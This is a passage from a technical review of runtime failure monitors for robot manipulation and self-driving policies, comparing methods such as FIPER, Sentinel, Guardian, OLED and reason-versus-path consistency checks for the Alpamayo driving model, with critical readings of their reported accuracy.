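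FAIL-Detect compares several measures of how unfamiliar an observation is. The most consistent one, logpZO, uses a network that transforms observations from successful runs into random noise with a known distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce unusually large noise vectors, so the score is the square of the vector's length. Another measure, random network distillation (RND), uses data from successful runs to train one network to copy the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is poor on unfamiliar data, so the score is the difference between the two outputs. FAIL-Detect then applies the same kind of time-varying threshold as SAFE.

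The average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. These averages use whichever measure did best in each case, so engineers who must choose one in advance should expect lower accuracy. When the researchers crumpled the towel beforehand or swapped it for a green one, a detector with thresholds calibrated in normal conditions sometimes raised false alarms on almost every successful run. Recalibrating in the new conditions helped, but it requires successful runs from each of them.

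*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor designed to distinguish harmless novelty from impending failure. It combines a novelty score from RND with the entropy of a batch of possible movements that the robot's control policy generates at each decision. The entropy is high when the movements are scattered and low when they form a few tight groups, even if those groups are far apart, as when the robot could equally well pick up any of three blocks. FIPER adds up each signal over a short window and, in its standard form, raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

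The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They averaged the results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%. The last column shows how far into a failed run the warning came, counting only the failures that FIPER caught.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Average time of warning |
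|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals | Simple quantile at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either signal | Simple quantile at each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The paper's main results use the threshold in the second row, which has a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO. But this threshold is set separately for each step, and a successful run can cross it at any of them, so the paper's bound on false alarms does not apply. The bound does apply to the conformal band, but its false positive rate was 16%, above the target range, probably because the test included altered objects and starting positions that the calibration runs did not.

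Large changes in a robot's plans from one moment to the next can also be a sign of trouble. Many control policies plan several movements, carry out the first few, then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which has a component called STAC that measures how much the overlapping parts differ. A robot that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again builds up a high score. STAC compares batches of plans because a robot that is working properly may also have several good options at once.

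STAC cannot detect a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. In simulated tests made up mostly of such failures, it caught 44% of them. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run to a general-purpose vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. Using both checks raised recall to 93%, but it also raised the false positive rate by 7 percentage points. The video check took an average of 14 seconds with the model used, but a stalled robot can usually wait. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. The sample is small, so a monitor that catches only three-quarters of failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

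STAC's accuracy depends partly on the length of the run. Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90% on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, while Römer and colleagues measured 71% on data from the same experiments. Agia's version adds up disagreement from the start of the run, so long runs get high scores, and failed runs tend to be long. Römer and colleagues added it up only over a recent window. They found that running totals can raise accuracy but delay the warning, and concluded that the totals detect failures mainly by the length of the run.

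STAC is also slower than logpZO. Xu and colleagues generated 256 plans per step for STAC, which took 1.45 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

### Finding the moment of failure

If a robot told to put a carrot in a bowl grasps the carrot correctly but then misses the bowl, SAFE's training labels the grasp as a failure too, because it gives the whole run one label. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses one label per run, but its monitor learns during training which steps the label should apply to. Like SAFE, the monitor uses the VLA's internal features.

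They train an LSTM on pairs of runs, one failed and one successful, and compare only the highest score in each. For each pair, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\big),$$

where $m$ is the required gap. With $m = 1$, a failed run that peaks at 0.7 and a successful one that peaks at 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. Training raises the failed run's peak and lowers the other. It leaves the remaining steps alone, so the good grasp can keep a low score.

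Another loss shapes the rest of the scores in the failed run. It treats the largest jump between consecutive scores as the start of the failure, and requires the average score from then on to exceed the earlier average by at least a set margin. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, the largest jump comes at the third step, and the averages are 0.15 before it and 0.7 from then on. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is zero because the averages differ by 0.55.

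Most of the monitor's accuracy comes from the loss that compares runs. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, this loss gave a balanced accuracy of 82.5% alone and 84.3% when combined with the loss based on the largest jump in the scores. The jump loss reached only 57.9% alone, because the largest jump is not very informative until the scores are somewhat related to failure.

Park and colleagues retrained SAFE for their own tests, which add the newer VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, the simulated benchmark VLABench and two sets of tasks on a real robot arm. The table shows balanced accuracy on new tasks.

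| VLA and test | Nearest neighbours | SAFE, MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 63.9% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 62.3% | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, VLABench | 70.4% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot with cubes | 65.8% | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot in a kitchen | 64.4% | 87.8% | 97.2% |

Hide-and-Seek did best in every row, although on VLABench it beat nearest neighbours by less than a percentage point. On familiar cube tasks, SAFE's MLP scored slightly higher than Hide-and-Seek, 99.2% against 96.6%. These figures cannot be compared with SAFE's original ones, because ROC-AUC covers every possible threshold, while balanced accuracy here depends on thresholds set for false alarm rates of 15% to 25%.

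The paper also reports a gain of about 19 points over a specially built version that copies the run's label to every step and applies a margin loss at each one. SAFE's MLP also copies labels, and the gain over it on new LIBERO-10 tasks was 6 to 9 points, which is a better guide to what an engineer would gain by switching.

### Training on altered scenes and instructions

A robot in a home will meet clutter, new objects and phrasings of instructions that its calibration runs may not have included. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares SAFE for this by adding distracting objects to a scene or rephrasing an instruction, for example from "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". The robot then attempts the task again, and the researchers add the new runs to the training data, the calibration data or both.

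The monitors were tested under stronger changes, including new tasks, different lighting and altered starting positions. The table shows F1 scores for detecting failures, averaged over target false alarm rates from 10% to 90%. The SAFECAST results are for the version that used altered runs in both training and calibration.

| VLA and setting | Always predicting failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
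| $\pi_0$, simulated | 52.7% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 83.1% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| $\pi_0$, real robot | 73.2% | 40.9% | 54.1% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real robot | 76.5% | 74.8% | 80.5% |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting, but with $\pi_0$ on the real robot, both had a lower F1 than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule's F1 of 73.2% implies that about 58% of the test runs failed. When failures are this common, a monitor can get a high F1 by flagging every run, even though it would prevent the robot from doing any work.

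Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) only between the operating points they tested, so a rule that always predicts failure scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5. With $\pi_0$ on the real robot, SAFE scores 0.263 and SAFECAST scores 0.381. Both would be worse than chance on the usual scale, but the paper's values can only be compared with each other.

Some of the improvement may come from having more data. For $\pi_0$ on the real robot, there were 44 ordinary training runs and 32 altered ones. Replacing the altered runs with 32 more ordinary ones would show how much the alterations themselves contribute. In simulation, changing both scenes and instructions worked better than changing either alone, which suggests that variety matters.

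Real runs are expensive, so the researchers also trained a monitor entirely in simulation and used altered versions of real runs only to set its threshold. This worked better than training and calibrating on the small set of real runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that neither approach restores the conformal guarantee.

### Predicting the effect of the next movement

The forecasting monitor in *ReAP* uses the robot's next planned movements as well as current observations. Without the planned movements, a monitor cannot predict, for example, whether the arm is about to knock over a cup. The *ReAP* monitor uses camera images instead of the internal features of the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model, so engineers can add it to a robot whose software they cannot inspect.

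One network compresses the current images into a short list of numbers and estimates the present risk. It trains on yet another way of spreading a run's label over its steps. Every frame of a successful run has a target of 0, while the target in a failed run of $T$ frames rises steadily, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1}, \qquad t = 0, 1, \ldots, T-1.$$

In a failed run of 201 frames, frame 50 has a target of 0.25. This avoids labeling the opening frames as failures, but it assumes that every failed run worsens steadily. If the robot drops a cup at frame 20, the target there is only 0.1.

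A second network predicts how the planned movements will change the list of numbers. The part of the first network that estimates risk then scores this prediction without further training. The present and predicted risks each have their own threshold, which varies over time, and the monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold.

The main measure in the tests is time-weighted accuracy, which gives more credit for early warnings. A failure caught 40% of the way through a run scores 0.6, a missed failure scores 0, and a successful run without a false alarm scores 1. The final score averages the results for failed and successful runs. The table covers LIBERO-10.

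| Monitor | OpenVLA, time-weighted | OpenVLA, balanced | $\pi_0$, time-weighted | $\pi_0$, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 58.4% | 71.5% | 75.1% | 87.4% |
| FIPER | 55.9% | 80.8% | 68.3% | 86.6% |
| SAFE, MLP | 62.2% | 68.7% | 75.8% | 86.9% |
| ReAP, present risk only | 67.1% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 83.8% |
| ReAP, present or predicted risk | 70.1% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 86.5% |

Adding the prediction improved both measures by about 3 points for each VLA. The full monitor had the best time-weighted accuracy but not the best balanced accuracy. With OpenVLA, FIPER was more accurate overall but warned much later. Its average warning came 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 33% for ReAP, with missed failures counted as 100%. Römer and colleagues' own figure of 30% for FIPER isn't comparable with the 81% because it leaves out missed failures.

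RND and FIPER learn only from successful runs, yet their balanced accuracy was at least as good as SAFE's with OpenVLA and about the same with $\pi_0$. Failed runs were therefore not essential for distinguishing success from failure on these tasks. Training on failed runs mainly gave earlier warnings, but this benefit was small with $\pi_0$, where SAFE's time-weighted accuracy was less than a point above RND's.

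Results for the same monitor differ between papers. SAFE's MLP has a balanced accuracy of 68.7% with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 in these tests, but Park and colleagues measured 82.3% on familiar tasks and 77.5% on new ones. The two papers use different target false alarm rates and different sets of runs. The gap between their results is larger than Hide-and-Seek's lead over SAFE on that benchmark, so determining whether Hide-and-Seek or ReAP is the better monitor would require testing both on the same runs.

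## A robot monitor that explains the failure it detects

A score like SAFE's can stop a robot, but it doesn't identify the mistake, so the robot may repeat it. A robot's planning software can use an explanation to change the next attempt, whereas a driver often has too little time to use one. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that provides such explanations. The monitor is a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes in images and text and answers in text.

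Guardian monitors robots that divide a task into subtasks. Before the robot moves, Guardian receives the instruction, the proposed plan and an image of the scene, and judges whether the plan would complete the task. After each subtask, it compares images from before and after to judge whether the subtask succeeded. Each time, it writes out its reasoning, then a verdict and a failure category such as "missing subtask".

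When Guardian checks a subtask after it ends, it can detect a failure but not predict one. If the gripper closes beside a mug, Guardian can trigger a second grasp before the arm moves to the drawer empty, but if the robot drops the mug on the floor, the warning comes too late to save it. Guardian's check on the plan comes before the failure, but it can only catch mistakes in the plan itself.

### Turning successful runs into failures

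Most robot datasets contain successful demonstrations and few failures. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, had already addressed this shortage with a program that altered successful demonstrations in a simulator. It changed each recorded movement in one of seven ways, such as loosening the grip midway or rotating the gripper wrongly. Because the program introduced the fault, it could also fill in a sentence giving the cause. The researchers used the resulting 49,000 image-question pairs, drawn from 79 tasks, to train a VLM, also called AHA, to answer whether a subtask had succeeded and, if not, to give a short reason.

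Pacaud and colleagues extended the idea to plans and to recordings of real robots. Their dataset has about 36,900 examples, roughly half of them successes. About 21,200 come from the RLBench simulator and 15,700 from the real-robot recordings in BridgeData V2. They used 30,900 examples for training and kept the rest for validation and testing.

The table uses the example of a robot that must put a red mug in a closed drawer to illustrate the planning failures and the simulated execution failures. The last column gives the share of each failure type that Guardian caught in tests.

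| Failure | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: wrong object | Picks up the blue mug | 63% |
| Plan: wrong state or placement | Puts the mug on top of the drawer unit | 90% |
| Plan: wrong order | Inserts the mug, then opens the drawer | 88% |
| Plan: missing subtask | Never opens the drawer | 86% |
| Plan: contradictory subtasks | Opens the drawer and closes it again before inserting the mug | 100% |
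| Execution: gripper stays open | Reaches the mug but does not grasp it | 86% |
| Execution: imprecise grasp or push | Closes the gripper beside the mug | 89% |
| Execution: wrong object | Grasps the blue mug | 85% |
| Execution: wrong state or placement | Leaves the mug on the edge of the drawer | 61% |

A language model rewrites correct plans to create the first three planning failures, and simple rules create the other two. For execution failures, a program changes the robot's actions in one randomly chosen subtask, and the simulator shows the result.

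Pacaud and colleagues create failures from old recordings of real robots by changing the instruction, since the robot's actions can't be changed. For example, a recording of a robot putting a carrot in a bowl becomes a failure when paired with "put the carrot beside the bowl". They also create failures by keeping the instruction and replacing the "after" image with the "before" image, as if the robot had achieved nothing. Swapping the two images can also create new successes, because a recording of a drawer opening then shows it closing. This added about 20% more successful demonstrations.

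These methods take little effort, but the real images never show a slip or a missed grasp, only a robot competently doing something other than what it was told. The "no progress" examples are even less realistic, because their two images are identical, whereas a robot that fails has usually moved its arm. Guardian caught 96% of these failures, which it could do just by noticing that the images matched. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) warn in *FailBench* that a detector can score well on constructed failures by recognising traces of how researchers made them.

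To check that their failure types were realistic, Pacaud and colleagues ran a robot control system called 3D-LOTUS++ on 92 simulated tasks and categorised three failures from each by hand. The mix of types was similar to the mix in the synthetic data. This supports the choice of categories but doesn't show that the synthetic images resemble real failures.

### Writing the reasoning from a known answer

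A larger VLM, InternVL3-38B, also writes a reasoning trace for each training example, a step-by-step explanation that leads to the verdict. It receives the images and instructions, along with information about the objects, their positions, the robot's state and, for failures, the cause. For a plan, it checks each subtask in turn and then assesses the whole plan. For an execution, it describes the "before" and "after" images, then decides whether the subtask succeeded. In one trace, it describes a gripper closed around a box of crackers and concludes that the robot has picked up the box. The traces average 118 tokens (words or parts of words).

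Giving the larger model the cause makes its trace more likely to end in the right verdict. But the model is then justifying an answer it was given, and the trace may mention things that the images don't show. If a gripper missed a mug by a few millimetres and the image is too coarse to show the gap, the model can still write that the fingers closed beside the mug. A monitor trained on many such traces could learn to state details that aren't visible in its images.

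Guardian is a fine-tuned version of the smaller InternVL3-8B. It processes each camera image separately, whereas AHA combines all the images into one grid, which reduces their resolution. In a test with four camera views, processing the images separately raised accuracy on simulated executions from 72% to 81%.

### Three ways to use the traces

Pacaud and colleagues compared three training modes. The accuracies are averages over four test sets.

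| Training | Output at run time | Accuracy, executions | Accuracy, plans | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Verdict | 81% | 78% | 0.68 s |
| Mixed: sometimes reasoning and verdict, sometimes verdict only | Verdict | 83% | 83% | 0.68 s |
| Reasoning, then verdict | Reasoning and verdict | 83% | 84% | 4.3 s |

Most of the benefit came from training on the traces. Writing out the reasoning at run time took six times as long and added only one percentage point on plans and nothing on executions. A robot that only needs to know whether to retry could therefore use the mixed version. The extra 3.6 seconds are worthwhile mainly if a person or a planner will use the explanation.

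### Results on other robots

Three of the test sets come from real robots, and Guardian's main training did not include them. RoboFail contains failures that researchers staged in front of a single camera. For UR5-Fail, Pacaud and colleagues ran 3D-LOTUS++ on a robot arm with three cameras and labelled each subtask by hand, so its execution failures happened naturally. RoboVQA is a set of questions about robots performing long tasks. The table shows accuracy on RoboFail and UR5-Fail, as reported in the original version of the paper.

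| Test | InternVL3-8B, no extra training | GPT-4.1 | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, executions | 77% | 82% | 86% |
| RoboFail, plans | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| UR5-Fail, executions | 71% | 79% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail, plans | 75% | 88% | 89% |

Guardian beat GPT-4.1 by only one of RoboFail's 30 plans, and it got about three fewer of the 140 UR5-Fail executions right. A later version of the paper compares Guardian with GPT-4o instead, and the two tie at 77% on UR5-Fail executions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the tie is weak evidence of how Guardian compares with current general-purpose models. Pacaud and colleagues also report that Guardian did best overall on RoboFail, UR5-Fail and RoboVQA, ahead of GPT-4o and several specialised detectors.

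Guardian needs varied training data to work on unfamiliar robots. Training on simulated failures alone raised average accuracy on UR5-Fail from 73% to 74%, and training on the altered real recordings alone lowered it to 69%. Training on both raised it to 83%.

Across the test sets with labelled failure types, Guardian caught 76% of failed executions and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. It was weakest when the robot moved the right object to the wrong place, because only the object's final position reveals the mistake. Most of these test examples are synthetic failures from the same two sources as the training data.

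Guardian did less well in an independent test by Navasardyan and colleagues, who collected recordings from 14 public sources. On the 13 sources that include both successes and failures, its average balanced accuracy was 63%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Guardian scored 74% on UR5-Fail executions, broadly matching its published result, so the low average was probably not due to running the model incorrectly.

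The original InternVL3-8B also averaged 63%. With the two sources that Guardian's developers created left out of the average, the original model scored 64% and Guardian scored 60%. Many of the recordings are videos of a whole task instead of images from before and after one subtask, which may have hurt Guardian, but the original model had the same inputs. The extra training therefore seems to have helped with failures like those in Guardian's own datasets and made the model slightly worse on others. The other four specialised detectors also scored below the models they were built on.

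### Feeding the explanation back to the planner

Suppose the plan for the mug and the closed drawer is to pick up the mug and place it inside. Guardian's reasoning might include that the drawer is closed in the image and that no subtask opens it. The robot's planner, which uses a language model, receives this text and can add the missing step, whereas the word "failure" alone would not indicate what to change.

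In a test on ten unfamiliar simulated tasks, Pacaud and colleagues fed Guardian's reasoning back to the planner in 3D-LOTUS++. The average success rate rose from 45% without a monitor to 54%. Some of this gain may come from trying again. In the original version of the paper, a warning made the system rerun its planning or movement software up to three times, and success rose by 3 to 8 percentage points on a larger set of tasks.

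The researchers also trained Guardian further on recordings from their real robot arm and tested it on the arm in three new tasks. Each task had five normal runs and five in which a person moved or swapped objects. In the normal runs, Guardian raised the success rate by 0 to 20 percentage points, which is at most one extra success per task. When a person interfered, the gains were 20 to 80 points. For example, the robot stacked cups in two of five disturbed runs with Guardian and in none without it.

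Duan and colleagues compared explanations from two VLMs, AHA and GPT-4o. A language model wrote plans, a simulator tried them, and one of the VLMs explained what had gone wrong so that the language model could try again. Over 30 trials, the success rate was 36.7 percentage points higher with AHA, or 11 more successes. Since the planner received explanations in both cases, this is better evidence that their quality matters. However, the VLM also decided whether the final plan met the goal, so better judgments may account for part of the difference. In another system, where AHA only checked whether subtasks had succeeded, it raised task success by an average of 5 points over GPT-4V.

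### Whether the explanations are true

Guardian's accuracy figures measure only its verdicts, not its reasoning. Pacaud and colleagues also compared the failure categories it assigned with the true ones. Most were correct, but they often failed to distinguish a gripper that had stayed open from one that had closed in the wrong place. The verdict would be "failure" in both cases, but the robot would need to close the gripper in the first and move it in the second.

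The researchers examined the reasoning in a human study of 300 examples, 100 each from UR5-Fail, RoboFail and RoboVQA. An annotator first checked whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the written analysis, and it always did. The researchers call this "faithfulness" and conclude that the reasoning shows how Guardian reached its decision. But the check only shows that the answer is consistent with the analysis. A trace could pass even if it described an empty bowl as full and concluded that the robot had succeeded. The check also doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the verdict, and the mixed version was just as accurate on executions when it wrote no reasoning.

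For each wrong verdict, the annotator also identified where the first error occurred. It was usually in the part of Guardian's explanation that describes the images (75% of cases on UR5-Fail, 68% on RoboFail and 93% on RoboVQA). The study did not check the descriptions behind correct verdicts, although those are the ones a planner would use to repair a real failure.

Other VLMs also generate false evidence. In one recording that Navasardyan and colleagues examined, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model, includes a "verification" that the apple is clearly visible in the bowl.

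The AHA paper tests the explanations by comparing them with reference sentences that give the true cause. One measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "the robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle" and the monitor's answer has "yaw" instead of "roll". The answer names the wrong rotation, but eight of its nine words match, so it scores 0.89 out of 1. A correct explanation in different words could score close to zero. On RoboFail, AHA's verdicts were right 64% of the time. Its explanations scored 0.28 on ROUGE-L and 0.47 when another language model rated their similarity to the reference.

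Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations also stay close to the seven failure types in its training data. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on a fixed list of failures essentially turns explanation into classification.

A more practical test is whether acting on the stated cause repairs the failure. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated a robot that has to turn a key with one hand while pushing a door with the other. The door stays shut if the hands act at different times, if the push is too weak, or both. They replayed 386 failed attempts with different corrections. Acting on a diagnosis that named a single cause repaired 211 of them. A better strategy was to check whether the hands had acted together, correct the force if they had or the timing if they hadn't, and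 correct both if that failed. This repaired 297 within two tries, as many as when the robot was told the true cause.

The single-cause diagnosis did badly because 119 of the attempts had two causes of failure. When the hand with the key was late, no camera or sensor reading could show whether the push had also been too weak, because the force required was hidden. The readings therefore couldn't support a confident diagnosis of a single cause in such cases.

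Bonin and colleagues also found that a VLM's answer can omit information that the network contains. They showed Qwen3-VL 8B two images of an attempt and asked whether a particular hand had been late. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations could identify the late hand almost perfectly, but the model's own answers ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance, depending on the wording of the question. Bonin and colleagues did not test Guardian, but their result is a reason not to treat a VLM's written explanation as a full account of what it has detected.

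### Explicit rules instead of free text

*OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks explicit rules while the robot is still working on a subtask. Each rule specifies when it applies, what counts as a violation and what counts as an exception. For instance, the rule about drops applies while the robot is carrying an object. It is violated if the object falls from the gripper, but not if the robot releases it properly or rests it on a surface along the way.

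A language model writes general rules from the instructions, objects and goals of earlier tasks, then adapts them to a new task using its instruction and first camera image. During the run, a vision-language model called Jev answers a fixed set of questions about recent images. It gives a probability for each permitted answer, such as "violation", "normal", "not applicable" or "uncertain", and writes no text. A typical request takes 0.33 seconds.

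A separate program issues a warning if a rule violation persists over consecutive checks, or if a goal remains unmet for several checks and the robot no longer seems to be working towards it. In one run, a marker fell from the gripper, and the probability that the robot had violated the drop rule rose to 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5. The explanation is the violated rule itself, which engineers can read and correct.

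Many of OLED's warnings may not come with such a specific reason, though, because a warning based on an unmet goal shows that the robot is stuck but not why. Depending on the dataset, removing the check for unmet goals lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 15 percentage points, while removing the rule checks lowered it by 1 to 4.

The table compares OLED with ViFailback-8B, a VLM trained to detect robot failures, on tasks that were not used to write the rules or set the thresholds.

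| Dataset | OLED recall | OLED false positive rate | OLED balanced accuracy | ViFailback-8B balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro, simulated | 76% | 10% | 83% | 80% |
| ViFailBack, real robot | 75% | 33% | 71% | 64% |
| SAFE-WidowX, real robot | 70% | 31% | 70% | 59% |
| SAFE-Franka, real robot | 68% | 60% | 54% | 51% |

OLED had higher balanced accuracy than ViFailback-8B on every dataset, but on SAFE-Franka it flagged more than half of the successful runs. Explicit rules make a warning easier to understand, but they still depend on a VLM interpreting the images correctly. When Sun and colleagues replaced Jev with GPT-6.1 Sol on the ViFailBack data, the false positive rate fell from 33% to 13% and recall fell from 75% to 65%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, each request took about nine seconds.

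Checking during the subtask can let the robot react sooner than it would with Guardian, but OLED, like Guardian, detects problems that have already begun. Among the failures it caught on ViFailBack, its first warning was off by an average of 58 video frames from the start of the problem as marked by annotators. Sun and colleagues have yet to connect OLED to a system that acts on its warnings, so it is unknown whether knowing which rule was violated would help a planner more than Guardian's free text.

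## Checking a driving model's stated reasons against its planned path

Guardian explains another system's failures, while some driving models write a reason for their own next manoeuvre alongside their planned path. If the stated reason is for a lane change but the planned path stays in the lane, at least one of them is wrong, and a monitor could raise a warning before the car follows the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open vision-language-action model from NVIDIA.

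Alpamayo 1.5 takes in the car's recent motion and images from four cameras. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), a network with 8.2 billion parameters writes the reason, and another with 2.3 billion generates a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The training data include 3 million written reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the previous version, describes how the developers linked each reason to one driving decision and included only the causes of that decision. A later stage of training rewards the model when its reason and path agree.

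The most accurate monitors in the study, unlike FusionMonitor or SAFE, are not trained on safety labels. Each gives a general-purpose model instructions, a few worked examples, the stated reason and the planned path, and the model rates how well the reason and path match. The researchers labelled reasons and paths by hand to test these monitors, not to train them.

### Whether the reason is reliable

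A path that faithfully carries out a bad reason would pass a consistency check, so Yu and colleagues first examined the reasons themselves. They counted a reason as reliable if it met three criteria:

- **Grounded:** the camera images support every fact it relies on. "Stop because the light is red" requires a visibly red light.
- **Safe:** the proposed manoeuvre would not create a serious hazard. Overtaking into the path of an oncoming car fails this test.
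- **Coherent:** the facts justify the manoeuvre. Moving into a merging vehicle's lane does not follow from a wish to give way to it.

The researchers ran Alpamayo in AlpaSim, a simulator with scenes reconstructed from real drives, and collected 150 pairs of stated reasons and planned paths. They judged the reasons from the camera video without looking at the paths, and found 100 reliable. Of the other 50, 43 had a grounding error, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent, with some failing two criteria. In one grounding error, the stated reason was to keep a distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

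Reasons were most reliable for routine driving, with 61 of 75 reliable for keeping to a lane and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle. Only 16 of 42 were reliable for lane changes and 3 of 10 for speeding up to overtake. These manoeuvres depend on facts that are harder to establish from the images, such as whether the next lane has a large enough gap. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the overall rate of 67% does not estimate how often Alpamayo's reasons would be reliable in ordinary traffic.

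People did this first check, and the study has no automated version of it. Of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set, 8 came with unreliable reasons. The monitor tests cover only the 100 pairs with reliable reasons, so they leave out those 8 paths.

### Whether the path carries out the reason

A path is inconsistent with the model's stated reason if it contradicts the stated manoeuvre, omits it or departs from it substantially. For example, a path that only slows the vehicle is inconsistent if the stated manoeuvre is to stop. The researchers labelled the safety of each path separately, according to whether driving it would create a hazard.

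| | Safe path | Unsafe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path matches the reason | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Path does not match | 19 | 7 | 26 |

Of the 26 mismatched paths, seven (27%) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones (3%). If mismatches were unrelated to safety, they would include at least seven of the nine unsafe paths only about once in 1,000 times. The connection is therefore unlikely to be chance, but nine unsafe paths are too few to measure its strength precisely. A monitor that reproduced the human consistency labels perfectly would flag 19 of the 91 safe paths, a false positive rate of 21%, and miss two of the nine unsafe ones.

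The labels are uncertain. Two of the researchers practised on 20 pairs, then one labelled the rest and the other independently labelled only ten of those. They agreed on reliability for nine of the ten, and on consistency and safety for all ten. Even perfect agreement on ten pairs is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%. In a separate set of 19 difficult cases, two annotators agreed on reliability for only 13.

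### Comparing words with waypoints

A reason such as "move over for the parked van" describes a manoeuvre relative to the road and other vehicles, while a path is a list of positions, so the two are hard to compare directly. Yu and colleagues built three monitors that compare them in different ways.

The label-matching monitor translates the model's stated reason and its planned path into actions from a fixed list. It looks up the reason in a dictionary of 200 phrases and uses the path's speed, acceleration and curvature to identify the car's actions. If any stated action is missing from the path or out of order, it issues a warning. The monitor fails when a reason uses a phrase that is not in the dictionary.

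The raw-waypoint monitor gives the driving model's stated reason and planned path to a judge, which can interpret unfamiliar phrases. The judge receives the car's position, speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds and rates from 1 to 5 how well the reason matches the path. A rating of 1 or 2 triggers a warning. The positions are relative to the car's initial heading, so on a curve the judge cannot easily tell whether the car is changing lanes or following the road.

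The lane-aware monitor adds measurements from a detailed map. A program lists the routes the car could take and calculates the path's sideways distance $e_k$ from the centre of each route at every point $k$. It selects the route with the smallest total

$$\sum_k e_k^2,$$

and gives the judge the distances from that route's centre, along with how much the path and the route turn.

In one case, the written reason is "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The path matches this reason, because the car moves 1.5 metres left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road bends to the right, so the path ends 6.58 metres to the right relative to the car's initial direction. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the raw-waypoint monitor wrongly flagged this path and the lane-aware monitor accepted it.

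### Accuracy and false alarms

The researchers tried four judges: the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, the larger open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Opus 5.5, and Jev, which OLED also uses. They ran each judge three times, and the table shows the run with the median F1. Times are medians per check and exclude preparing the judge's input.

| Monitor and judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matching paths flagged (of 74) | F1 | Unsafe paths caught (of 9) | Time |
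|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.002 s |
| Raw waypoints, Qwen | 22 | 28 | 0.58 | 6 | 27.2 s |
| Raw waypoints, DeepSeek | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 5 | 2.9 s |
| Raw waypoints, Opus | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | 5 | Not measured |
| Raw waypoints, Jev | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 6 | 0.09 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 7 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 7 | 3.8 s |
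| Lane-aware, Opus | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | 7 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, Jev | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 7 | 0.10 s |

Lane measurements helped every judge, mainly by reducing false positives. The small Qwen model with lane measurements beat Opus without them. Some of the gain may come from the instructions and examples, which the researchers also adapted for the lane-aware version.

The remaining errors are partly due to missing information. The judge receives no measurements of other vehicles, so whether the car is keeping its distance from the one ahead has to be inferred from the car's own speed. In one case, Qwen flagged a path as inconsistent because the car accelerated slightly, although the annotators considered it consistent and safe. Judges can also apply stated reasons too literally. Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres per second.

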